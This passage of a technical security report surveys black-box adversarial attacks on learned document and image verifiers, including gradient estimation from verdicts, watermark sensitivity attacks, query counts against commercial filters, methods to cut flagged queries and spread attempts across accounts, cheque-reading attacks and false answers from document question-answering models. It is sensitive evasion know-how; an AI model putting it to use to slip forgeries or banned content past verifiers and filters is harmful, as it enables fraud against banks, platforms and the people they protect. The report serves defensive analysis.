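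Their method is easiest to follow when the rejected set is convex and the costs of separate changes add up. With *D* features, the attacker tests the 2*D* points reached by spending a budget *C* on a single feature, up or down. If the classifier rejects all of them, convexity implies that it rejects every combination of changes costing *C* or less. If it accepts one, the attacker can evade it at cost *C*. In the toy example, a budget of 0.9 fails in all four directions and a budget of 1 succeeds in one, so the minimum cost of evasion is between 0.9 and 1. Bisecting the budget narrows this range. The table gives the number of queries needed to come within a factor of 1 + *ε* of the minimum cost, where *L* is the number of bisection steps.

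| Convex set | Measure of cost | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Sum of the changes | At most 2*D* × *L*, and in the worst case at least the larger of *D* and *L* |
| Accepted | Sum of the changes or straight-line distance | About *D*⁵, apart from logarithmic factors |
| Rejected | Straight-line distance | In the worst case, exponentially many in *D* |

Suppose there are 100 features, and the attacker initially knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to come within 10% of it. Then *L* is 7, and 1,400 queries are enough in the first case. In the second case, *D*⁵ is ten billion, so a polynomial bound can still allow far more queries than any forger could make.

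The exponential bound in the last row is

((1 + *ε*)² / ((1 + *ε*)² − 1))^((*D* − 2)/2)

An attacker may need about 1.3 million queries for 100 features, and a 63-digit number for 1,000, to come within a factor of two of the shortest distance (*ε* = 1). This is because a small pocket of accepted points could lie in almost any direction, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many substantially different directions. However, the bound applies only to finding near-minimal changes. By testing the same 2*D* points, an attacker can find an evasion within a factor of roughly √*D* of the shortest distance, or ten times the minimum for 100 features. That may be enough for a forger, since the false document has to be legible but does not have to resemble any particular original.

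Some of the assumptions hold for a document network. The classifier has to stay fixed during the attack, and a deployed verifier stays fixed between updates. The attacker also needs one accepted example, which anyone with a genuine licence has.

The convexity assumption holds for neither the rejected set nor the accepted set. Suppose two photographs show the same genuine card from the same position, one too dark to pass and one too bright. Their average may be well exposed and pass, so the rejected set is not convex. Averaging two correctly exposed photographs of different people's licences produces a double exposure with two faces and overlapping names. Any useful verifier should reject that image, so the accepted set is not convex either.

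The theorems also assume that the attacker can submit any point in the feature space. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may know only some of the features, may receive noisy answers and has to submit real objects, such as emails. Constructing an email with chosen feature values is generally difficult. A forger who uploads a file controls its pixels but not the features that a network computes after the service crops and resizes the image, and a forger who must photograph a physical card has even less control.

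### Estimating a gradient from verdicts

Since a deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum for small changes, an attacker near the boundary can treat it much like the toy verifier. The aim is to estimate the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which small changes raise it fastest. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to do this from verdicts alone. For an image *x* on the boundary, their estimate is

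*g*(*x*) = (1/*B*) Σ *φ*(*x* + *δu_b*) *u_b*

where the sum runs over *b* = 1 to *B*. The terms are as follows:

- *u_b* is a random direction of length 1, with one component for every pixel value.
- *δ* is a small step size, so *x* + *δu_b* is the image after a slight random change.
- *φ* is the verdict on the changed image, +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection.
- *B* is the number of random directions, and hence of queries.

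Multiplying each direction by its verdict keeps the directions that led to acceptance and reverses those that led to rejection. The resulting directions all point towards the accepted side, and their sideways parts tend to cancel when averaged.

At the toy verifier's boundary point (4, 2), the true gradient's components along *a* and *b* have a ratio of 2 to 1. Four probes, one in each direction along *a* and *b*, give an estimate of 1 to 1. Eight evenly spaced probes give 2.4 to 1, and the estimate approaches the true ratio with many random directions.

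Chen and colleagues also bounded the error caused by the step size. The cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9*L*²*δ*²*d*² / (8‖∇*S*‖²)

Here *d* is the number of pixel values, ‖∇*S*‖ is the length of the true gradient, and *L* now measures how quickly the gradient can change from point to point. A cosine of 1 means the directions agree. As *δ* shrinks, the bound approaches 1.

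Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, so one verdict will usually be more common than the other. If all the probes passed, the formula would return only an average of random directions. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the mean verdict from each verdict and divide by *B* − 1 instead of *B*. If 90% of the probes pass, the mean is 0.8, so each acceptance has a weight of 0.2 and each rejection, being rarer, has a larger weight of −1.8.

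The full attack starts from any accepted image and works towards the image the attacker wants. Each round bisects between the current accepted image and the desired one to reach the boundary, estimates the gradient there, and takes a step along it, halving the step until the result is accepted. The next round starts from that result. The first round uses 100 random directions to estimate the gradient, and the number grows with the square root of the round number.

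The convergence proof assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient, and it guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the accepted image nearest to the target. It also requires a smooth score. Many networks are built from piecewise linear functions whose gradient jumps between pieces, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. Within each piece, however, the gradient is constant and the estimate should work.

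Image size raises a more practical difficulty. Chen and colleagues set *δ* to the distance between the current image and the desired one, divided by *d*. For an image with three million values, a step of this size changes each value by at most about one three-millionth of the brightness range on average. Rounding to 256 levels per value would erase such a small change, and if the forger has to go through a camera, its noise will also hide it. The forger therefore has to take larger steps, and the error bound, which contains *δ*²*d*², may then guarantee nothing.

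The bound describes the average estimate, so it leaves out the further error caused by using a finite number of probes. When *B* is much smaller than *d*, the cosine for a single estimate is typically about √(2*B*/(π*d*)). With 100 probes and three million values, the cosine is 0.005, which corresponds to almost a right angle. With 1,000 adjustable properties instead, it is 0.25. An attacker therefore gains a great deal by searching over a few well-chosen properties. Even a poor estimate can bring some progress, and researchers have measured how many queries the whole process takes in laboratory attacks.

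### Watermark detectors attacked through their own answers

Watermarking researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. A digital watermark is a faint pattern, hidden in an image or recording, that a detector can find if it has the secret. Copyright owners wanted to give the public detectors, for example inside media players, which meant anyone could test altered copies.

The simplest detectors multiply each pixel value by the corresponding value of the secret pattern, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Such a detector is a linear classifier whose weights are the secret pattern. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described the sensitivity attack on these detectors in 1997, eight years before Lowd and Meek's paper on spam. The attacker brings a marked image close to the decision boundary, changes one component at a time, and combines the changes that alter the verdict.

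Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, asked whether an attacker could deduce the secret from a black-box detector, and how much work that would take. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) used the law of large numbers to prove that one of Kalker et al.'s algorithms converges. Learning the secret is worse for the owner than losing one watermark, because an attacker who knows the secret can add the watermark to other images as well as remove it.

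*Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (Venkatesan and Jakubowski, 2005) proposed making the answers less predictable as a defence. The detector uses secret coin flips to pick subsets of the data, tests each subset and takes the median result. Randomness near the boundary disrupts bisection, but a forger can overcome it by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. If each query uses fresh coin flips and returns the correct verdict 60% of the time, the majority of 101 repeated queries is correct about 98% of the time.

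In a public contest that opened in December 2005, the European research network ECRYPT challenged participants to erase the watermark from three greyscale images without degrading them beyond a set limit. A website told them whether each altered image still contained the mark. Westfeld (2006), in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, reports that a first sensitivity attack produced contradictory answers. Of 4,096 frequency components tested in one image, 308 removed the mark whether increased or decreased. Westfeld thought the detector's decoding step had probably randomised the boundary.

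Westfeld then restarted from a version in which large changes to just a few components had already erased the mark. Each query tested whether spreading the change over one more component would allow all the changes to shrink. After about 100,000 queries per image, around 95% of the pixels were unchanged and none had changed by more than four brightness levels out of 255. The contest at first allowed each internet address 40 queries a day, so 100,000 queries from one address would have taken almost seven years. By the time of this attack, the organisers had raised the limit to several thousand. At 3,000 a day, 100,000 queries take about a month.

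For years, watermarking and machine learning researchers developed such attacks separately. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, pointed out that both groups were trying to find the smallest change *t* for which the verdict on *x* + *t* is the one the attacker wants, so methods from one field can be used in the other. One watermarking attack, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, needs only the detector's yes-or-no answers, not its decision function. It finds the smallest such change if the boundary is convex, and Quiring and colleagues note that it also applies to non-linear classifiers. A document network usually has a non-linear boundary, so the attack may still work there, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

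### Proofs that favour the defender

Some classifiers reveal almost nothing useful. Lowd and Meek give the example of a rule over *n* on-or-off features that accepts exactly two inputs. An attacker who has one of them can find the other only by trying candidates. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ candidates, and each rejection eliminates only one. Digital signatures withstand unlimited checking for a related reason. A document network cannot be so selective, because it has to accept photographs of millions of genuine cards in varied lighting, including photographs it has never processed.

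Other proofs guarantee that no small change will be enough. Suppose a verifier of black-and-white scans compares each image with a genuine template and a forged one, which differ in 200 pixels, and accepts the image if the genuine template is at least as close. A forger whose image is identical to the forged template must change at least 100 pixels for it to pass. More generally, if a unit of change can raise the score by at most *K*, a forgery that falls short of the threshold by *g* needs at least *g*/*K* units of change. Researchers who attacked cheque-processing systems in an experiment described later also proved that classifiers that are strongly robust in this way exist for black-and-white images.

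A guarantee about the size of a change does not limit the number of queries. A forger who has both templates could bisect the 200 differences between them and reach the boundary in eight queries. The change would be large, but that would hinder the forger only if it spoiled the false content or a reviewer noticed it. Ordinary training also does not keep *K* small, so the guarantee holds for a document network only if the developer builds in a limit on *K* and proves that it applies.

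A defender can also give up some accuracy to leak less information. El Choubassi and Moulin analysed this trade-off for watermark detectors in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*. They assumed that the attacker knows the detection rule and the threshold but not the secret pattern, and uses bisection to turn verdicts into measurements. Fisher information then limits how precisely any method can estimate the pattern from many measurements.

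In their example, the most accurate detector has a Fisher information of 3,183 for each component of the pattern. A deliberately mismatched rule reduces this to 412, so the attacker needs almost eight times as many measurements for the same precision. For a signal with 1,000 components, the upper bound on the detector's error rate rises only from 0.09% to 0.14%. The attacker still succeeds eventually, because precision keeps improving with more measurements. These figures depend on known statistical distributions for the image and the secret pattern, and on independent Gaussian noise in the measurements. The eightfold gain does not carry over to a document network, because its weights have no known distribution.

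The strongest recent guarantee concerns watermarks in AI-generated images. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) starts from schemes that hide the mark in the random numbers from which an image generator begins. An earlier defence disguised the detector's boundary with a secret rotation of those numbers. Its security proof covered attackers who collected watermarked images but could not query the detector. Lee and Chang showed that a batch of queries reveals the rotation. Because the scheme used the same rotation for every image, recovering it once exposed them all.

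Their replacement creates a fresh secret transformation for each image. A separate long-term secret hides the random number that the detector needs to reconstruct that transformation. The proof uses a game with a fixed order of events. The attacker first collects watermarked and unmarked samples, submits a batch of queries and receives all the answers. The attacker then receives a new watermarked image and must remove its mark without changing the image beyond a set limit or making further queries.

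Lee and Chang proved that no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as strong. No proof could lower that factor for their scheme. Enough noise will still destroy the watermark, but queries made in advance give the attacker almost no help beyond that factor. For the practical version of the scheme, the proof also assumes that standard cryptographic components are secure.

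Lee and Chang chose batched queries partly because public services limit the rate for each account. An attacker can spread a prepared batch over many accounts, but an attacker who probes adaptively has to wait for each answer before choosing the next query. A document forger has the false document from the start and can revise it after every rejection, which the game does not allow. The theorem also concerns removing a mark that the detector recognises, while the forger wants to get an image accepted.

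The most important difference is that the new watermark scheme relies on a generator that puts a fresh secret into every image. A learned verifier has no such link with the document's issuer and applies the same weights to every submission. Like the broken scheme with its single rotation, it is vulnerable because what a forger learns from one card can help with the next, until the operator changes the model.

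## Laboratory attacks on image classifiers and forgery detectors

Most measurements of how many queries probing takes come from networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as dog breeds and household objects. The attacker starts with a photograph of, for example, a spaniel and looks for a nearly identical image that the network labels as something else. An untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which usually takes many more queries. A learned verifier has only two verdicts, so the distinction disappears, but a forger, like a targeted attacker, has only one useful outcome.

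### From 100,000 queries to fewer than 100

The Boundary Attack of 2017 was the first to work from labels alone. It starts from an image that already has the label the attacker wants, takes small random steps towards the original photograph, and undoes any step that loses the label. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the attack originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Chen and colleagues, whose HopSkipJump attack uses the gradient estimate described in the previous section, attributed part of the Boundary Attack's inefficiency to the steps it has to undo.

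Early attacks with access to scores needed no fewer queries. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) used natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that estimates the gradient from the scores of random images near the current one. The network returned its ten highest class probabilities, and the attack had to make it assign a randomly chosen label without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of the brightness range. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of 1,000 photographs, with a mean of 104,342 queries. The paper that replaced it, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), added results for an attacker who sees only the top label. It deliberately set no realistic limit on the number of queries in its tests.

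Later attacks needed far fewer queries. *Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), uses the classifier's scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. It changes small squares of the image at random positions, and it cut the average number of queries for untargeted attacks by a factor of 1.8 to 3 relative to the best earlier method. Among attacks that use only labels, HopSkipJump succeeded more often and made smaller changes than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries, according to the survey *Back in Black* (2021).

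*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) presents DPAttack, an attack that often succeeds within 50 queries. It makes its first guess without any queries. It measures which coarse and fine patterns vary most within the photograph and adds noise with a similar mix, because networks tend to be sensitive to those patterns. The noise raises pixel values in some small patches and lowers them in others. DPAttack then flips the direction of the change in groups of patches and keeps the flips that bring the decision boundary closer.

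The table shows the share of photographs on which each untargeted attack succeeded. No attack could change a pixel value by more than 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 of 255 levels. ADBA was the strongest earlier attack, and CLIP is a large model trained on images and their captions.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump, ResNet-50 | ADBA, ResNet-50 | DPAttack, ResNet-50 | DPAttack, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
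| 10 | 0% | 0% | 37.0% | 21.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 78.5% |

The HopSkipJump column probably understates that attack's effectiveness. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues on another ResNet-50, it met a stricter limit of eight levels on half the photographs with a median of 3,591 queries. Here it succeeded on only 21% with 5,000 queries. The top row slightly overstates DPAttack's performance, because the researchers chose that version's patch size for its average success in these tests. The version that selects its own patch size uses about 15 queries to do so.

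Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial services that label everyday photographs. Under the same 5% limit, the self-adjusting version succeeded on 75% of images at Tencent, 90% at Baidu and 100% at both Google and Imagga, with about 20 queries on average. Networks trained on adversarial examples were harder to fool. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack fooled an ImageNet network trained this way on about half of the photographs.

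Targeted attacks still need many more queries than untargeted ones. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares its own methods with 13 earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It measures how far the altered image still is from the original after a given number of queries, rather than setting a limit on the change. The table converts these distances for the network Inception-v4 into a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, in brightness levels out of 255.

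| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 21.9 | 5.7 | 38.9 | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| ARS-OPT | 22.9 | 4.6 | 32.3 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse changes only | 12.3 | 1.9 | 29.1 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| PARS-OPT, with two surrogate models | 4.9 | 1.5 | 21.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

ARS-OPT uses momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The third row shows the gain from searching over fewer properties, as the theory predicts. Even so, the best targeted attack changed a typical pixel value by more than 21 levels after 2,000 queries. A targeted attacker starts from a photograph of something else, which may still be visible in the result at that stage. For a forger who starts from a genuine licence, the corresponding flaw would be a faint trace of the real holder's name or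 face.

### When each rejection has a price

An attacker who pays a fixed fee per query wants to keep the total low. A social network, however, will accept thousands of ordinary pictures from one user but suspend the account after a few forbidden ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore counted rejections separately. They call a query flagged if the model assigns it to the class that the attacker is trying to escape, and they define the cost of an attack as

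cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged

where *c*₀ is the small cost of any query and *c*_flagged is the much larger cost of a flagged one. In the attacks they tested, half or more of the queries were flagged, because both bisection and gradient estimation test points on either side of the boundary.

To reduce that share, they borrowed from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker can likewise start from an accepted image and move towards the forbidden one in small steps until the first rejection. If the line between the two images has 10,000 steps, bisection takes about 14 queries, half of them flagged, while going step by step takes up to 10,000 queries with only one flagged. The two-egg version takes steps of 100 until the first rejection, then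 single steps from the last accepted image. It needs at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

This search suits attacks that measure distances. HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to check which side of the boundary random points are on, and about half of those points are rejected. An older attack, OPT, measures the distance to the boundary in each random direction, so it can use the step-by-step search almost throughout. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a typical change of about 6.6 brightness levels on a ResNet-50. The figures for the reworked HopSkipJump and both large totals were calculated from reported ratios.

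| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, reworked | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| HopSkipJump, reworked with OPT's gradient estimate | about 1.1 million | about 610 |

OPT thus moves from last place to ahead of the original HopSkipJump, but only if accepted queries count for almost nothing. The trade-off between flagged and accepted queries was much better for RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value. Its reworked version needed 103 flagged queries instead of 244, and only about 290 accepted ones.

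The same researchers tried RayS on a commercial filter for sexual images, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another filter had rated as explicit. The original attack made 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the reworked one made 311, 79 of them flagged. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta does, the attacker would need 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the reworked one. The filter was harder to evade than the laboratory models, probably because it accepted ordinary image files with 256 levels per colour, which rules out very fine adjustments. The final images had visible changes of up to 32 levels, but their content was still recognisable.

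An attacker also needs many accounts to make a million accepted uploads, as Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) pointed out in *Rewriting the Budget*. At 2,400 posts a day, the limit on X, the uploads would use up the daily allowance of about 400 accounts, while 100 flagged posts would lose the attacker only ten accounts if each survived ten violations. Their method adapts to how much worse a rejection is for the attacker than an acceptance. If a rejection counts as nine acceptances, each search query tests a point one tenth of the way from the accepted end to the rejected end. To estimate the gradient, the method moves the random points further into the accepted region and gives extra weight to the rejections that still occur. When a rejection counted as 1,000 acceptances, the two changes together roughly halved the distortion that HopSkipJump left after the same weighted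 number of queries. When it counted as two or five, the gains were generally small.

These reductions would be hard to achieve against an identity check. A social network user can post thousands of similar pictures, but a bank opens an account when it accepts a document, and no applicant can open thousands of accounts with slightly different licences. Acceptances and rejections are both scarce, so a forger would need an attack that uses few queries of either kind.

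### Surrogate models and where they fail

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) explain in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that a surrogate can be another network trained for the same task. It need not learn from the target's answers. Transfer attacks prepared on such a network work surprisingly often, even if the two networks were trained on different data, and they leave no series of similar queries for the operator to notice. But because the attack is fitted to the surrogate, it may fail against the target.

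Combining a surrogate with queries is more reliable. The attacker takes a direction from each of the surrogate's gradients and queries the target to see how useful it is. Xu and colleagues tested this on CLIP, whose image network was a transformer, using the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ConViT as surrogates.

| Surrogate | Success with 2,000 queries | Success with 10,000 queries |
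|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 65.8% |
| ConViT | 43.3% | 69.1% |
| Both | 48.7% | 78.8% |

The surrogate with the more similar architecture helped more, and two surrogates helped more than one. In the targeted attacks on Inception-v4, the benefit shrank as the number of queries grew. PARS-OPT initially performed much better than ARS-OPT, but the two were almost equal after 20,000 queries. Surrogates are therefore most useful to attackers who can make only a few queries, as is usually the case for forgers.

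All these networks were trained on photographs of everyday objects. Liu and colleagues warn that attacks guided by a surrogate are much less effective when the surrogate's architecture or domain differs from the target's. A forger who trains a surrogate on public mock-ups, which contain laboratory artifacts, could easily have this problem.

The forger could instead train the surrogate on the verifier's answers. The surrogate needs examples from both sides of the boundary to learn where it lies, so this method also produces flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues note this but did not measure how many flagged queries it produces.

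### Detectors of altered faces and generated images

Face-forgery detectors are a better guide to document verifiers than ImageNet networks, because they give one of two verdicts and the attacker has to get "real". The first attacks on these detectors used white-box access, transfer from other models, or the detectors' scores. *Exploring Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Face Forgery Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attack that used only the verdicts.

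Standard attacks failed almost completely at first. They begin by adding random noise until the label changes, which works on ordinary image classifiers, but a forgery detector classifies a noisy face as another kind of fake. The researchers instead started with a real face and adjusted it using FaceNet, a public face-recognition network, so that FaceNet's internal features for the image moved further from those for the fake. This worked because recognition networks and forgery detectors respond to many of the same features, so the attacker didn't need a surrogate model trained on forgeries. The attack then used bisection to bring the image close to the fake and refined it with random changes to its frequencies.

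The table shows results on FaceForensics++, a public dataset of manipulated videos. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 5% of the brightness range, and HopSkipJump also started from a real face.

| Detector | Accuracy without attack | HopSkipJump: median queries (success) | New attack: median queries (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 190 (100%) | 12 (100%) |
| Xception | 95.2% | 186 (100%) | 12 (100%) |
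| EfficientNet-b4 | 95.6% | 191 (96%) | 34 (97%) |
| ViT | 93.5% | 188 (80%) | 42 (100%) |
| F3Net | 97.5% | 187 (83%) | 114 (100%) |
| M2TR | 97.9% | 188 (81%) | 60 (100%) |

The attack uses its first ten queries for bisection, so a median of 12 means half of the fakes passed almost immediately afterward. F3Net and M2TR, which look for traces of forgery in an image's frequencies, took more queries to fool but were no safer in the end. Their high accuracy on unaltered fakes did not reveal this weakness. JPEG compression hardly slowed the attack, because the attack had changed low frequencies as well as the high ones that compression removes.

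The altered faces also worked against detectors for a different dataset. Chen and colleagues prepared them on a second dataset, CelebDF, and tested them on detectors for FaceForensics++. The alterations raised the share of fakes that passed from 9% to 60% for a ResNet-50 and from 18% to 81% for a ViT.

With a limit of 1,000 queries and changes of up to 16 levels, 66 of 100 fakes passed Tencent's commercial detector, again after a median of 12 queries. Tencent's separate face-comparison service matched only 38% of those 66 to the right person, so about a quarter of the fakes passed both checks. Allowing changes of up to 32 levels let 75 fakes past the detector, but the comparison service matched only 27% of them. RayS failed on every image because its first step turned the picture black and the service could find no face. A forger would face a similar conflict, having to change a card enough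 to pass the authenticity model while keeping its portrait and text usable for the other checks.

Detectors of fully generated images have the same weakness. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on several detector designs for images from diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. Attackers who could query the detector succeeded more than 90% of the time, even against ensembles that combine several networks. The networks in an ensemble tend to rely on the same fragile traces, so one alteration can fool them all.

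D4 gives each network its own set of frequencies, so an attacker has to alter several sets at once. Dividing the frequencies this way is possible because image generators leave traces throughout the spectrum. A detector that used only about 6% of the frequencies, chosen at random, still performed well. Against D4, the success rate of the attacks fell to 28%. The researchers did not try to defend against white-box attackers, and image generators have changed a great deal since 2022. The design may also suit documents less well, because a card with one altered digit in the birth date contains far less evidence than an image that is artificial throughout.

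### Training a generator against a verifier

The attacks so far alter one image at a time. A forger who wants many forgeries could instead train a generator whose output passes. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were built on this idea. One network, the generator *G*, turns random numbers *z* into images, and a second, the discriminator *D*, estimates the probability that an image is real. In the original formulation, both train on the same quantity:

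E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

The first average covers real images *x* and the second covers generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the total and the generator's weights to lower it. The discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel to make an image look more real, and the generator's weights change accordingly. After many rounds, the generator produces images that the discriminator can hardly distinguish from real ones.

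A learned verifier can take the discriminator's place. The forger trains the generator to raise the average score *s*(*G*(*z*)), with a penalty if the image loses the required name or face. With white-box access, the forger can use the verifier's gradient directly. With score access, the forger can use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Nicks and colleagues showed in 2024 that this kind of training also works for text, by tuning a language model against detectors of machine-written text. With decision access, the reward is only 0 or 1, and the generator has nothing to learn from as long as every forgery fails.

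Unlike a discriminator, a deployed verifier does not improve along with the generator. Training can therefore end with images that exploit one flaw in the verifier but look nothing like genuine documents. An update to the verifier could then make the generator useless.

Training the generator also takes many queries, since even a modest run of 1,000 updates with 64 images each needs 64,000 scores. No identity service would give one applicant that many, so the forger would have to train against a published model or a surrogate and hope that the results transfer. But once trained, the generator can produce any number of forgeries without further queries, whereas DPAttack has to start again with each photograph.

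### Five tries per account

Suppose a service allows five tries per account and reveals only its verdict. The next table shows how many accounts an attacker would need for some of the measured query counts. The attacks had different aims and different limits on how much they could change an image, so only the rough scale is comparable.

| Attack and target | Queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
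| NES on Inception-v3, targeted | 104,342 (mean) | 20,869 |
| HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, untargeted | 1,752 (median) | 351 |
| Reworked RayS on a commercial image filter | 311 (median) | 63 |
| DPAttack on commercial labelling services, untargeted | about 20 (mean) | 4 |
| Face-forgery attack on Xception | 12 (median) | 3 |

A limit of five tries would defeat the first two attacks in practice and make the third laborious. It would hardly hinder the last two if the forger could open a few accounts that the service did not link.

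The two low figures depend on conditions that an identity service may not meet. In both experiments, the attacker sent exact pixels straight to the model, which an upload form roughly allows but a camera does not. Each answer also came from that model alone, whereas a bank's refusal may reflect other checks. Xception was among the easiest of the six detectors to fool. F3Net took a median of 114 queries, which would have required 23 accounts.

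A forger can also spread attempts over different forgeries. With five queries per photograph, DPAttack succeeded on 20.5% of the ImageNet photographs. If a forger had the same success rate with each of ten cards, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.795¹⁰, or about 90%. The rate for forged cards could be far lower, because that test counted any wrong label as a success. But a limit on attempts per account does not restrict how many cards a forger can submit under different names.

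## Laboratory attacks on documents, on screen and on paper

Attacks on photographs usually change many pixels by a few brightness levels each. Many programs that read documents first convert the image to pure black and white, which removes such small changes, so the attacker has to flip pixels from black to white or the reverse. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack designed for this case and tests it on licensed software from companies that supply cheque-processing systems to major US banks.

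### How software read $701 on a cheque for $401

The attack requires access to the software's confidence scores. In its simplest form, it flips one pixel, records how far the software's confidence in the correct text falls, restores the pixel and tries the next. After testing every pixel, it keeps the flip that lowered the confidence most and starts another round. It stops when the software misreads the text or the number of flipped pixels reaches a limit.

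Some of the handwritten amounts in these tests filled images of about 50,000 pixels, so each round would have taken about 50,000 queries. Isolated black dots on white paper would also be easy to see. Balkanski and colleagues therefore allowed flips only where black meets white, so that the changes look like slightly rough ink. They also noticed that pixels next to a useful one are often useful too, and that pixels useful in one round are often useful in the next. The attack tests these pixels first, and if the best of them lowers the confidence by at least 0.1, it flips that pixel without testing the rest.

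The attack's success depends heavily on which pixel the researchers flip. When they attacked Tesseract, an open-source text reader, with the printed word "idle", most single-pixel flips raised its confidence in the correct word, so random flipping would have achieved little. Yet for about half of 100 four-letter words, one well-chosen flip made Tesseract read a different English word.

A cheque is harder to attack because it gives the amount twice, in digits and in words. A separate model reads each one, and the system flags the cheque if the readings differ or either model's confidence is low. The attacker therefore has to make both models read the same wrong amount. Each model returns scores for only a few likely amounts, and on an unaltered cheque the true amount may be the only one on both lists. In that case, no wrong amount has scores from both models that the attacker could use to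 guide changes to the cheque.

Balkanski and colleagues dealt with this by first lowering both models' confidence in the true amount, without aiming at a particular replacement. Other amounts then rose in the models' lists. Suppose the digit model now gives 701 a score of 0.20 and 901 a score of 0.30, while the word model gives them 0.15 and 0.02. The attack takes the lower of the two scores for each amount and chooses the amount for which it is highest, here 701 with 0.15. It then alters the digits and the words separately until both models read the amount as 701.

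The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques, or 17.1%. On one cheque for $401, both models read $701 with a confidence of at least 80%. The researchers report that both models were at least 50% confident in 76.5% of the successes, although no whole number out of 19 gives that percentage. In these high-confidence cases, the attack made the following changes on average, in images 1,000 pixels wide:

| Part of the cheque | Pixels flipped | Queries |
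|---|---|---|
| Amount in digits | 11.77 | 1,615 |
| Amount in words | 14.85 | 8,757 |

If each account allowed five tries, these 10,372 queries would take more than 2,000 accounts, and the attack would still fail on most cheques. Balkanski and colleagues had no such limit because they had licensed the software, although they describe the cost per query as significant. A forger with a copy of a verification product could likewise test images in private and submit only the finished one.

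This attack changes what the software reads and is unrelated to whether the cheque is genuine. A person would still read $401. The success rate is therefore weak evidence about learned verifiers, but the search method can be used against any verifier that returns scores. Requiring two models to agree made the search longer and less successful but did not prevent the attack.

The same requirement would be less of an obstacle on an identity card. The cheque attacker wants software to misread the document, whereas a forger usually wants the software to read the false name or date correctly. The forger can print the same false date on the face of the card and in the machine-readable zone, so the two readings will agree without any attack, but the card still has to get past the authenticity model.

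### False answers and hidden instructions

Some newer systems have no separate text reader. A document question-answering model takes an image and a question, such as "What is the invoice total?", and writes the answer directly. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, attacked two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, with 1,000 documents from a collection of invoices. They had white-box access and knew the question in advance. They tried to make the model give a chosen false answer, such as "No Answer", while the page looked almost the same to a person.

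| Model | Area altered | Largest change, in levels out of 255 | Success with one chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | Whole page | 8 | Nearly 100% |
| Pix2Struct | One corner | 96 | Nearly 100% |
| Donut | Whole page | 32 | Just under 80% |
| Donut | One corner | 96 | Below 20% |

The altered corner was a square with sides 15% the length of the page's shorter side, or about 3 cm on an A4 page. Pintore and colleagues suggest that an attacker could place such a patch in a stamp, watermark or logo.

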